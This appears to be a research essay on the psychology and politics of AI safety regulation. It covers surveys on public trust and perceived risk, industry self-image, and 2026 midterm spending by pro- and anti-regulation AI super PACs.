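A company could resent a bad image without knowing or caring whether it differs from how the company sees itself. Other mechanisms are needed to explain why a mismatch between the two images would lead to opposition, and psychologists have proposed several.

Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled around the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked to the people he met. He reported in *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961) that they saw America much as Americans saw them. Each side believed the other was an untrustworthy aggressor whose government deceived its own people. When both sides think this way, each sees the other's precautions as preparations for an attack and takes precautions of its own.

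The harshest opponents in the AI debate hold mirror images of each other, each thinking the other is gambling with people's lives. Marc Andreessen writes in his manifesto that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and many safety advocates fear that building it quickly will cause far more. The images that companies and everyone else hold of each other are less alike. Critics of AI companies mostly doubt their motives, whereas developers mostly doubt whether regulators can do the job. A developer who thinks a regulator is slow has less reason to see its rules as hostile than one who distrusts its motives.

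People also dislike criticism from outsiders. In experiments by the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues, participants took more offence at criticism of their own country, and agreed with it less, when they thought it came from a foreigner than when they thought the same words came from a fellow citizen. People seem to assume that insiders criticise a group because they care about it, while outsiders may have worse reasons.

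AI developers would therefore probably take a complaint about weak testing better from a colleague than from a senator. When employees sign a statement asking the government for help, their managers may see it as loyal concern, but they may see a nearly identical demand from a campaign group as an attack. However, the finding is about how people receive criticism, and it doesn't show that they then oppose the policy the critic supports. A manager could be offended by a senator's speech and still see that the senator's bill would do some good.

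People in a conflict often misjudge the other side's motives. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) asked Israelis, Palestinians, American Democrats and American Republicans what motivated each side in their conflicts. People tended to say that their own side acted more from love of its members than from hatred of the other side, and that their opponents acted more from hatred. Those who saw a greater difference were generally less open to compromise, which makes sense, because a concession won't satisfy an opponent who acts from hatred.

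An executive who believes that safety advocates hate technology would see little point in conceding an audit to them. But Waytz and his colleagues studied hatred, whereas critics usually accuse AI companies of greed. People can make a deal with a greedy opponent by changing the incentives, for example with heavy fines. The finding may therefore explain developers' attitudes to their critics better than it explains the critics' attitudes to developers.

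Finally, people tend to overestimate how badly others think of them. Lees and Cikara ran seven experiments and a survey, with a total of 4,282 participants, asking how members of another group would feel about something the participants' own group had done. People consistently expected a more negative reaction than the other group actually had. Those whose guesses about American politics were furthest off were also more likely to assume the worst about the other party's motives.

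The error appeared when groups competed but not when they cooperated. Participants also made it when guessing the views of an unnamed group, and even of their own group's members. It may therefore reflect general pessimism about how people will react to what one's group does in a contest, rather than a particular belief about the opponents.

Other researchers have found the same thing elsewhere. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and a second sample of 2,707 in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*. Members of each party thought the other disliked and dehumanised them about twice as much as it did. *The general fault in our fault lines* repeated two of Lees and Cikara's experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using locally important divisions, and found the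 error in most of the countries. Guvensoy's doctoral dissertation (2025) found it among Black and white people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. People who had more positive contact with the other group guessed more accurately, though accurate guessers may also find such contact easier.

The evidence comes from so many places that it would be surprising if AI developers were free of this exaggeration. But the studies are about groups of citizens, and unlike them, a company such as OpenAI can commission a poll to find out what the public thinks of it. OpenAI also both argues with the public and sells to it, so the relationship is partly cooperative, and Lees and Cikara found no exaggeration in cooperative relationships. A marketing department might even overestimate how much the public likes the company.

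### What accurate information can remove

Some invented ratings illustrate how much an AI company's resentment could shrink if it learned what the public really thinks of it. Each rating scores the company's good intentions from 0 to 100. S is the company's rating of itself, O is the public's rating of the company, and M is the rating the company expects from the public.

| Invented ratings | A company that expects too much hostility | A company that expects too little |
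|---|---|---|
| S, its own rating | 80 | 80 |
| O, the public's rating | 45 | 45 |
| M, the rating it expects | 25 | 60 |
| Image mismatch, S − O | 35 | 35 |
| Meta-perception error, M − O | −20 | +15 |
| Gap it feels before learning O, S − M | 55 | 20 |
| Gap it feels after learning O | 35 | 35 |

A company can't see O directly, so its sense of injustice depends on the difference between how good it thinks it is and how good it thinks people believe it to be. That gap is S − M. We can split it into two parts:

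S − M = (S − O) − (M − O)

For the first company, the felt gap is 55 = 35 − (−20), where 35 points reflect a real difference of opinion and 20 come from the company's own mistake. Suppose it now reads an accurate poll and believes it. M rises from 25 to 45, the mistake disappears and the felt gap falls to 35. If resentment is proportional to the gap, it falls by a little over a third. The 35-point gap remains because the public rates the company lower than it rates itself.

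The poll would make the second company feel worse. It expected a rating of 60 and learns that the true figure is 45, so the gap it perceives grows from 20 to 35. Learning the truth about public opinion calms a company only if it had feared something worse, and nobody knows whether real AI companies do. Moore-Berg and colleagues add that a belief about what others think, unlike dislike, can be factually wrong, so reducing each may take different methods.

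The remaining 35-point gap will shrink only if O or S changes. The company could try to raise O by showing people that it behaves well, but research on warmth suggests that this is slow. According to Fiske and colleagues, people attribute an unfriendly person's good deeds to circumstances, while a single mean act can ruin a reputation for kindness. People may therefore assume that a company publishes its safety tests only because a bill is before Congress, but they would take one concealed accident as a sign of its true character. The company could also lower S by deciding that its critics are partly right, which would close the gap without changing anyone else's mind.

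### What the theories predict for each group

All the main theories imply that the public would support safety rules. People who think a company is capable but doesn't care about them have good reason to want someone to check its work, and even more reason if they also fear for their jobs or values. Public opposition would have to come from distrust of someone other than the companies, such as the officials who would enforce the rules.

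Both theories predict that companies will resist regulation, but they differ on which rules. If interests matter most, a company should fight the most expensive rules hardest and accept cheap ones, even if their wording is insulting. If pride matters most, it should object to rules that imply distrust, such as having government evaluators in its offices, even when they cost very little. It should object less to disclosure rules, because a company that publishes its own safety plan is still speaking for itself. These explanations are hard to tell apart using the proposals now before Congress, because the rules that imply the most distrust, such as licensing and limits on development, also tend to cost the most.

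Reactions within a company should vary with how much people identify with it. Executives and founders have staked their reputations on being careful, so they have the most to lose from a rule that implies they aren't. Employees who doubt that the company is careful may see the rule as supporting their side of an internal argument. Tajfel and Turner also expect people who are unhappy with their group to leave it if they can. That would fit the researchers who have resigned over safety. A possible drawback is that the people most sympathetic to regulation may be the ones who leave.

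Safety advocates should want strict rules, and they may also oppose weak ones. An advocate who believes that companies act in bad faith will suspect any bill a company supports, and could reject a useful disclosure law because Anthropic helped write it. The company might then conclude that nothing will satisfy its critics and stop making offers. A clash of images could therefore block a rule that both sides would have accepted if someone else had proposed it.

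Legislators and regulators are harder to predict because they belong to several groups at once. A senator who shares her constituents' view of AI companies should support regulation for the same reasons they do. She may also want to protect her own pride. If developers tell her Congress doesn't understand AI, she could become more determined to regulate it, or hire better advisers. Sherif thought leaders have limited freedom because followers abandon a leader who strays too far from their views when negotiating with the other side. That limits both a senator whose voters are angry with AI companies and a chief executive whose investors expect the next model by spring.

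## What makes members of the public oppose safety rules?

People who think badly of AI companies tend to want more rules for them, so the companies' poor image probably doesn't cause public opposition to safety rules. Low fear of AI explains opposition better. Many people distrust government or suspect the industry's motives, but many of them support rules anyway. Fear of falling behind another country seldom makes people want weaker rules, though it may make them more willing to accept the loss of existing ones.

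### Trust in AI companies

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 82 percent of Americans thought AI and robots needed careful management. Most Americans had no opinion of any AI company then, so dislike of OpenAI can hardly explain the result, although some respondents may have been thinking of Facebook.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, examined the link between trust and regulation using a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. They measured trust in AI companies by averaging three answers: how far people trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought AI's creators could control all its current and future versions. They looked at policies to slow AI down, through public campaigns or government regulation,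 and at outright bans, including bans on AI smarter than humans and on the data centres large enough to train it.

The table shows how strongly each attitude was associated with support for these policies. The first column of figures gives simple correlations. The second compares people who are alike in age, sex, income, politics and similar traits, and in the other kinds of trust. The third compares people who are alike in all these ways and also see AI as equally risky.

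| Attitude and policy | Simple correlation | Allowing for background and other trust | Allowing for perceived risk too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies, slowing AI | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI companies, bans | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology, slowing AI | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Trust in AI technology, bans | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government, slowing AI | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
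| Trust in government, bans | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk, slowing AI | 0.60 | – | 0.49 |
| Perceived risk, bans | 0.64 | – | 0.59 |

The figure of −0.27 is in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically are from the average. One standard deviation is 1.56 points on the seven-point scale for slowing AI, so someone whose trust in the companies is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.4 points below the average of 4.8. That score of about 4.4 is still on the side of slowing down, since 4 is neutral. Trust in AI companies seems to make people lukewarm supporters of regulation more often than opponents.

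Perceived risk has the strongest relationship with both policies. Adding it to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 28 to 46 percent for slowing AI, and from 20 to 46 percent for bans. It also halved the figure for trust in companies in the case of slowing AI and wiped it out in the case of bans. The arithmetic shows where the rest went:

- Slowing AI: −0.27 = −0.14 + 0.49 × (−0.27)
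- Bans: −0.11 = 0.05 + 0.59 × (−0.27)

The number in brackets, which follows from the others, means that someone with one standard deviation more trust in AI companies sees AI as about a quarter of a standard deviation less risky, other things being equal. Multiplying that number by the strength of the link between perceived risk and policy views gives the part of the relationship between trust and policy views that goes through fear of AI. That part is about half of the relationship for slowing AI and all of it for bans.

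These calculations would give the same results whichever attitude came first. If distrust of the companies makes people afraid of what they build, then fear is one of the ways distrust leads people to want rules, and the larger figures, −0.27 and −0.11, are better estimates of its effect. If people are afraid of AI to begin with and think badly of anyone who would build it, then fear produces both the distrust and the wish for rules, and the smaller figures are more accurate. People who favour regulation for political reasons might also criticise the companies to justify their view, in which case even the smaller figures are too big. News can also change all three attitudes at once, since someone who reads that OpenAI's agents have hacked another company may become more frightened, less trusting and keener on rules. Bullock and colleagues interviewed people only once and point out that they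 couldn't test what causes what.

One of the questions also mixes trust with risk, because a person who doubts that developers can control future versions of their AI is judging how dangerous the AI is as much as how trustworthy the developers are.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but this conflicts less with the American result than it seems to. They controlled for perceived risk, so their finding should be compared with the last column of the table, where the link is weak for slowing AI and absent for bans. They also asked only whether AI requires regulation, which people can agree to without wanting to slow AI down.

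Trust in firms mattered more when Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose who should develop the rules. People who trusted technology firms had a weaker preference for government over firms, though even they leaned slightly towards government. Someone who thinks well of Google may accept that AI needs rules but be more willing to let Google help write them.

### How firm the opposition is

A German survey suggests that many people who reject AI regulation haven't thought much about it. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, carried out for the German government in June 2023. Ninety percent said there should be legal requirements for AI. The survey provides more information about the other 10 percent, but it can't be used to test the American results on trust in AI companies because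 the interviewers didn't ask about it.

The researchers used a Bayesian network, which is a map of how survey answers depend on one another. Each answer is a point on the map, and an arrow from one point to another means that knowing the first answer helps predict the second. A computer tries many arrangements of arrows and looks for one that fits the data well without too many arrows. The researchers repeated this on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the arrows that appeared reliably. They can use the map to estimate, for example, how likely someone is to want legal requirements if she thinks the European Union's AI rules, then still a proposal, are too strict.

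Views of the EU rules accounted for 33 percent of the variation in support for legal requirements, more than anything else. Voting intention accounted for 13 percent, and having recently come across AI in the media for 12. The map's probabilities also make it possible to work out what the opponents of legal requirements thought of the EU rules:

| View of the EU rules | Share of all respondents | Share of this group who oppose legal requirements | Share of all opponents |
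|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 7% | 21% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 8% | 38% |
| Too strict | 11% | 27% | 31% |
| Don't know | 8% | 12% | 10% |

About a fifth of the opponents said both that AI needs no legal requirements and that the EU's requirements were too weak, which is hard to make sense of. Opponents who found the EU rules appropriate may have meant that nothing more was needed. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample both rejected legal requirements and thought the EU rules too strict. Among all those who thought the rules too strict, 73 percent still wanted some legal requirements for AI. Most people can't have had a settled opinion of the EU rules, because only 23 percent had heard of them.

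Opposition was also higher among people who paid less attention. Eighteen percent of those who hadn't recently seen or heard anything about AI in the media opposed legal requirements, compared with 8 percent of those who had. By voting intention, opposition was 6 percent on the left, 12 percent on the right and 16 percent among everyone else, a group that includes non-voters.

In the German survey, fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for 88 percent of the variation in views of the EU rules but less than 1 percent of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements at all. In the American survey, perceived risk was the best predictor of support. This difference probably comes from the questions. Nearly every German surveyed wanted some kind of law, whether or not they were afraid, and fear affected how strict they thought it should be. The American questions were about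 slowing AI down and banning parts of it, which are already strict measures.

The map's arrows are weaker evidence of cause and effect than they look. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from beliefs about AI to voting intention. That assumption is sensible, but it means the map could not have shown that worry about AI changes how people vote. Thinking the EU rules are too strict is also closely connected to not wanting rules partly because the two questions are similar.

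### When the industry looks better

If an industry's bad image increases support for rules, a better image should reduce that support. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who hears something good about the industry.

The closest test of how company behaviour affects support for regulation comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. When firms adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes to limit the harm they did, all three groups became less inclined to seek much harsher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

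These experiments are good evidence that voluntary action can weaken demand for laws, but they don't establish that a better image is the reason. People may have come to think better of the firms, or they may have decided that the problem was partly solved and so seen less need for laws, even if their opinion of the firms hadn't changed.

Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with AI companies' voluntary commitments, although the White House accord would suit it well. If people respond to these commitments as they do to environmental ones, the accord should weaken public demand for binding rules, but by less than a promise from the whole industry would. The accord could also strengthen that demand. Once OpenAI has hired an outside auditor, its rivals will find it harder to argue that outside audits are impractical, and voters may wonder why the law doesn't require them.

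The environmental result is awkward for safety advocates because a company that voluntarily tests its models well may reduce support for a law meant mainly to bind its less careful competitors. Malhotra and colleagues describe modest self-restraint as a strategy that firms can use to prevent stricter regulation.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's effect on the environment or to read nothing. Favourable texts described how AI can save energy, for instance in buildings, and unfavourable ones compared AI's electricity use to that of whole nations. Each kind came in two versions, one attributed to a scientist and one to the news. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100.

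| Message | Belief that AI is good for the environment | Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| None (average score) | 8.5 | 41.7 |
| Favourable (change) | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| Unfavourable (change) | −29.4 | +5.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues write in their summary that favourable messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points, and if the messages had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7 percent of the time, above the usual cut-off of 5 percent. Among the favourable messages, only the one attributed to the news met the cut-off, with a fall of 6.0 points. The evidence that unfavourable messages raised support is somewhat better. But the researchers had predicted the direction of each effect and tested only for changes in that direction. Testing for changes in either direction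 would double these probabilities, and only the unfavourable message from a scientist, which raised support by 7.6 points, would then meet the cut-off.

For both favourable and unfavourable messages, each point of change in AI's environmental image went with about a fifth of a point of change in support for regulation. If that rate held to the top of the scale, convincing everybody that AI is wonderful for the environment would lower average support from about 42 to about 23, which is still well on the side of regulation.

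The favourable message, which said that AI saves energy, raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. This was a much larger effect than it had on support for freeing AI companies from rules, partly because the message was largely about buildings and so gave a direct reason for the subsidy.

The experiment concerned a technology's effect on the environment. It included no questions about safety rules and did not describe the companies as honest, careful or greedy, so it is only an indirect test of whether a better image of AI developers would reduce support for testing or licensing. Together with the work on voluntary programmes, however, it indicates that persuading the public to think better of AI companies would probably make people slightly less keen on rules, if it had any effect.

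### Distrust of government

Someone could think badly of OpenAI and still oppose a safety rule because she expects the government to handle it badly. The survey by Bullock and colleagues seems at first to contradict this, because people who trusted government were no more in favor of slowing AI than people who didn't. On a single plain question about trusting governments, those who expressed more trust were less in favor of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28.

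The explanation is that some people are more trusting in general. People who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people with either of those kinds of trust tended to support restrictions less. But among people who trusted OpenAI and ChatGPT equally, those who trusted the government were more likely to want AI slowed down (0.23 in the table).

That figure comes from a measure that averaged three questions, two of which asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. It falls to 0.09 when only the question about trust is used. So confidence that the government can regulate AI probably matters more than trust in the government. A voter who thinks regulators are honest but no match for Google has little reason to back a law that those regulators would have to enforce.

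Even so, many people who distrust government want it to act. In the Veleonis survey, the share of voters who wanted more federal regulation of AI and the share who distrusted Congress to handle it add up to 141 percent, so at least 41 percent held both views. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that trust in government made no difference to whether people thought AI requires regulation, but people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules developed by government.

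People's trust in the government also seems to depend on whom they are comparing it with. In Morning Consult's survey, Americans trusted the federal government even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Yet Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that they trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe. Inspecting AI is a different job from using it, and Anthropic would be judging its own product. Many Americans have also never formed an opinion of Anthropic, which makes it easier for the government to be the more trusted of the two.

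Some people oppose government intervention on principle. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualism was one of the main values behind Americans' attitudes to AI, along with egalitarianism, dislike of risk and scepticism about technology. An individualist in this sense thinks people should be free to run their own affairs and live with the results. She could oppose licensing OpenAI for the same reason she opposes licensing hairdressers, without having a particular opinion of either.

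The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025. Majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but they went on to favour all five of the survey's proposals for domestic AI regulation. The group's director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unregulated AI. Similarly, conservatives in the Engagious focus groups disliked the idea of more regulation but accepted particular measures. Distrust of government may therefore predict how people respond to the word "regulation" better than it predicts what they think about compulsory testing.

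### Rules that the industry asks for

Many people suspect regulatory capture. In June 2026, Verasight asked American adults why AI companies propose regulations. Forty-three percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15 percent thought both motives counted equally. A third were unsure.

Most people who were suspicious of the industry still wanted rules. In the same survey, 89 percent of respondents favoured making companies disclose safety test results. Even if everyone who didn't favour disclosure was suspicious of the industry, about three quarters of the suspicious group must have favoured it. They may distinguish between a rule and the companies backing it, or they may not have been thinking of Anthropic's or OpenAI's lobbying when they answered the question.

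To find out whether suspicion reduces support for a particular rule, researchers would have to keep the rule the same and change who proposed it. The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg comes close. Among other features, it varied whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules. People were only about 3 percentage points less likely to choose a package if firms would develop it, a far smaller effect than that of the safety goal.

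The penalty varied by place and subject. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government to firms, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. For rules on AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries were indifferent on average. But "technology firms" is a vague phrase, and a bill might do much worse if opponents called it "the OpenAI bill" in advertisements, particularly if they also explained how it would hurt OpenAI's smaller rivals.

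Suspicion that AI companies are shaping rules to benefit themselves can still affect politics without changing average public opinion, because the activists and reporters who follow AI policy will learn who drafted a bill even if most voters never do.

### Rivalry with other countries

Politicians who oppose AI regulation often argue that it would let another country lead in AI. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended against regulation, arguing that it would keep the United States from dominating AI worldwide, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, says France and Germany have pushed for a more business-friendly approach.

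This argument presents a foreign country as the threatening out-group, whereas the reasoning about stereotypes concerns how the public and AI companies see each other. If the argument works, some voters may come to see OpenAI or Google as representing their own country.

Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett, psychologists at the University of Kent, tested the argument in four studies in the United States, Britain and Australia. They appear to have published only a short abstract so far, in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a meeting of European social psychologists. The abstract gives the direction of each result but not the size of the effects.

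In Study 1, a survey of 913 people, those who felt more threatened by out-groups were more likely to endorse deregulating AI, and so were those who trusted AI more. Collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and doesn't get the recognition it deserves, also went with support for deregulation. So did social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. As with trust in companies, a survey can't show which attitude came first. People who dislike regulation may find talk of foreign threats more convincing because it supports what they already think.

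In Studies 2a and 2b, two experiments with 762 participants in total, some participants read appeals about the threat from AI development by an out-group. The appeals made them feel more threatened, so participants did not ignore them, but the appeals did not increase explicit support for deregulation. A large effect on support is unlikely, but the studies could have missed a small one. If the researchers divided participants evenly between an appeal and a comparison text, even the two studies combined would reliably detect only a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

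In Study 3, appeals of the same type made the 595 participants more willing to let the government revoke rules on AI. Veitch and colleagues attribute this to what they call soft attitudes, such as tolerating the change, accepting it and thinking well of the leader who makes it.

Support means wanting something to happen, while consent means going along with it once someone else has decided. A voter might tell a pollster that she opposes repealing a law on AI testing. Then the president repeals it and says the country can't fall behind China. She still wouldn't have chosen this, but she thinks he probably has his reasons, and she neither writes to her senator nor changes her vote. Pollsters would count her as a supporter of regulation both before and after the repeal.

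The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence that soft attitudes explain it. The researchers randomly chose who read an appeal, but they could only measure, not assign, how tolerant people then felt. Tolerating a decision is also so similar to consenting to it that tolerance hardly explains consent. And participants were responding to a study, with no opposing campaign telling them what they stood to lose.

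Polls that set safety against competition between countries are consistent with the finding on explicit support. In the Fox News poll, only about a fifth of American voters put staying ahead of China first. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89 percent of respondents in Britain agreed that companies shouldn't release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. It also reports that 38 percent agreed that keeping up with other countries is important, even if this means lighter rules.

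In the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people preferred safety to innovation about as strongly for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing, even though rivalry should matter most for weapons, where falling behind could cost lives. They had all just read a short introduction that mentioned battlefield advantage as one of AI's benefits. They also favoured international rules more for warfare than for the other two uses.

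Whether people preferred national or international rules depended partly on their country's position in AI. In five of the seven countries, people preferred international regulation. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers: Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. An American who wants strict testing at home might therefore hesitate over a treaty that binds the United States, particularly if she doubts that China would keep to it.

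None of these polls measures consent, so they don't conflict with Study 3. The British figures suggest who might give it. In that poll, 89 percent agreed that AI should wait until it is proved safe, and 38 percent agreed that keeping up with other countries is worth lighter rules. Those shares add up to 127 percent, so at least 27 percent of respondents agreed with both statements. That is about seven in ten of those who accepted lighter rules. People who hold both views could defend a safety rule or not object to its repeal, depending on which concern a politician has raised most recently.

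Voters' consent matters more for removing safety rules than for creating them. California and Illinois have already passed safety laws, and a president or Congress that wanted to override them would need voters only to accept the change, not to demand it. A pollster could test whether citing competition with China makes voters more willing to accept an override. The pollster would tell half of a sample that Congress had overridden California's disclosure law to keep pace with China, tell the other half only that Congress had overridden the law, and ask everyone whether they would hold it against their representative.

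## Do AI companies resist rules because they feel misjudged or because rules cost them?

Cost and competition explain more of the AI industry's conduct than feeling misjudged does. Investors and executives spent heavily to oppose state rules in 2025 and 2026, then held back in the general election even though criticism of them was getting harsher. But neither explanation accounts for why OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposite sides, since the two companies face similar criticism and would bear similar costs.

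### What each explanation predicts

Two senators could propose the same compulsory audit, one praising OpenAI's engineers and the other calling them reckless. If companies resist rules because they feel misjudged, OpenAI should fight the second senator's bill harder. If they resist because rules cost them money, it should treat the two bills alike and fight hardest against rules that delay its products, expose it to lawsuits or don't apply to its rivals.

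In real politics, the effects of criticism and cost are seldom easy to separate, because the harshest critics usually propose the most expensive rules. The useful cases are those in which criticism and cost changed independently, or in which companies facing similar criticism behaved differently.

A bill's expected cost also depends on how likely it is to pass. Suppose one bill would cost a company $100 million but has a 2 percent chance of passing, while a milder one would cost $20 million and has a 50 percent chance. The expected costs are $2 million and $10 million, so a company that cared only about money would fight the milder bill harder. An outsider who overlooked the odds could think the company was acting out of wounded pride.

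### Money in the midterm elections

In August 2025, the same summer that the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The founders modeled the network on a cryptocurrency committee that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's biggest donors were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

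Leading the Future wants one federal framework for AI instead of state rules. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta started a separate committee, partly to counter state regulation. On the other side, two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want AI regulated. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million that Public First's committee, Public First Action, had raised.

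The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (two races not yet called) | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's House primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

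Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One was Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points.

Its best-known success was the defeat of Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the losing side, so spending alone can't explain his defeat.

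The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. They also had to make sure their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Publishing a protocol is cheap for a company of that size. The cost of the duty to avoid unreasonable risk is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how a court would interpret it.

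The committee had a practical reason to spend eight million dollars making an example of Bores, a single state legislator, because other legislators would see what happened to him. Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight, told *Wired* that the network was trying to intimidate lawmakers out of supporting any AI safety rules. She is an opponent, but her account fits the cryptocurrency model that the network copied.

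The network's advertisements don't settle the question. One accused Bores of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would crush innovation and eliminate jobs in New York, and another, for a Texas Republican, didn't mention AI. Neither claimed that critics had misjudged AI companies, but advertisers choose messages they think will move voters, and few voters would care that a technology executive felt misjudged.

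The timing of the spending is more informative. HR NEWS reports that *The Intercept* analysed federal records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *The Intercept* linked the drop in spending to growing public dislike of data centres and AI. If insults drove the industry's spending, it should have risen that autumn, when criticism was harshest.

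The retreat doesn't prove that the donors felt no resentment, since even angry donors can decide not to waste money. Public First pulled back too, which suggests that both networks were mainly responding to the odds of winning. It also takes less money to influence a primary. Leading the Future thought its money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

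The donors' motives may also differ from the companies'. Brockman gave his own money. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in many start-ups, so a rule that barely affected OpenAI might worry them a lot. The donors also have political interests beyond AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns, but in September 2026 he withdrew a further $25 million planned for Leading the Future.

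### Similar criticism, different positions

Voters surveyed in May 2026 had an unfavourable view of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has nevertheless often supported safety rules, which suggests that a bad reputation isn't enough to make a company resist them.

In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" and asked Congress for a national transparency standard, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. A year later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported several recent state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices. California's law fits that description. He also said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic was proposing.

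Most of the industry wanted Congress to override the states, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Companies have a financial reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, and they may also expect a weaker law from Washington. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would adopt the approach of the California and New York laws nationally and permanently stop states from passing their own. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi, who blogs about AI safety, points out that enforcement would depend on one official in the Commerce Department. If that official lost interest, the states couldn't step in.

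Anthropic's position on New York's law is less clear. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, accuses Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of falsely saying that the RAISE Act would harm small companies. The $100 million threshold supports the accusation, at least for companies below it. Yet Anthropic later became the main funder of the network that spent $15 million on the law's author.

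Pride could explain why Anthropic and its rivals differ on safety laws, since a company that sees itself as the careful one may feel flattered by them. But this explanation came after the fact. If pride can lead one company to support a law and another to oppose it, we can't use it to predict their positions without first knowing what each company is proud of.

Financial interest doesn't easily explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic either, since they are close rivals and a testing law would delay both. Anthropic might expect to comply more easily, but this is a guess because nobody has published the two companies' compliance costs. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic's leaders support rules because they think AI is more dangerous than Brockman, Andreessen or Meta's executives do. That disagreement may not come from either side feeling insulted or protecting its profits.

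### Anthropic and David Sacks

David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's AI adviser, publicly attacked Anthropic over its support for regulation. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of him, traces the attacks to a podcast in May 2025. Sacks accepted that mass unemployment and uncontrollable AI were legitimate worries, but said Anthropic exaggerated them and that "there is an agenda here".

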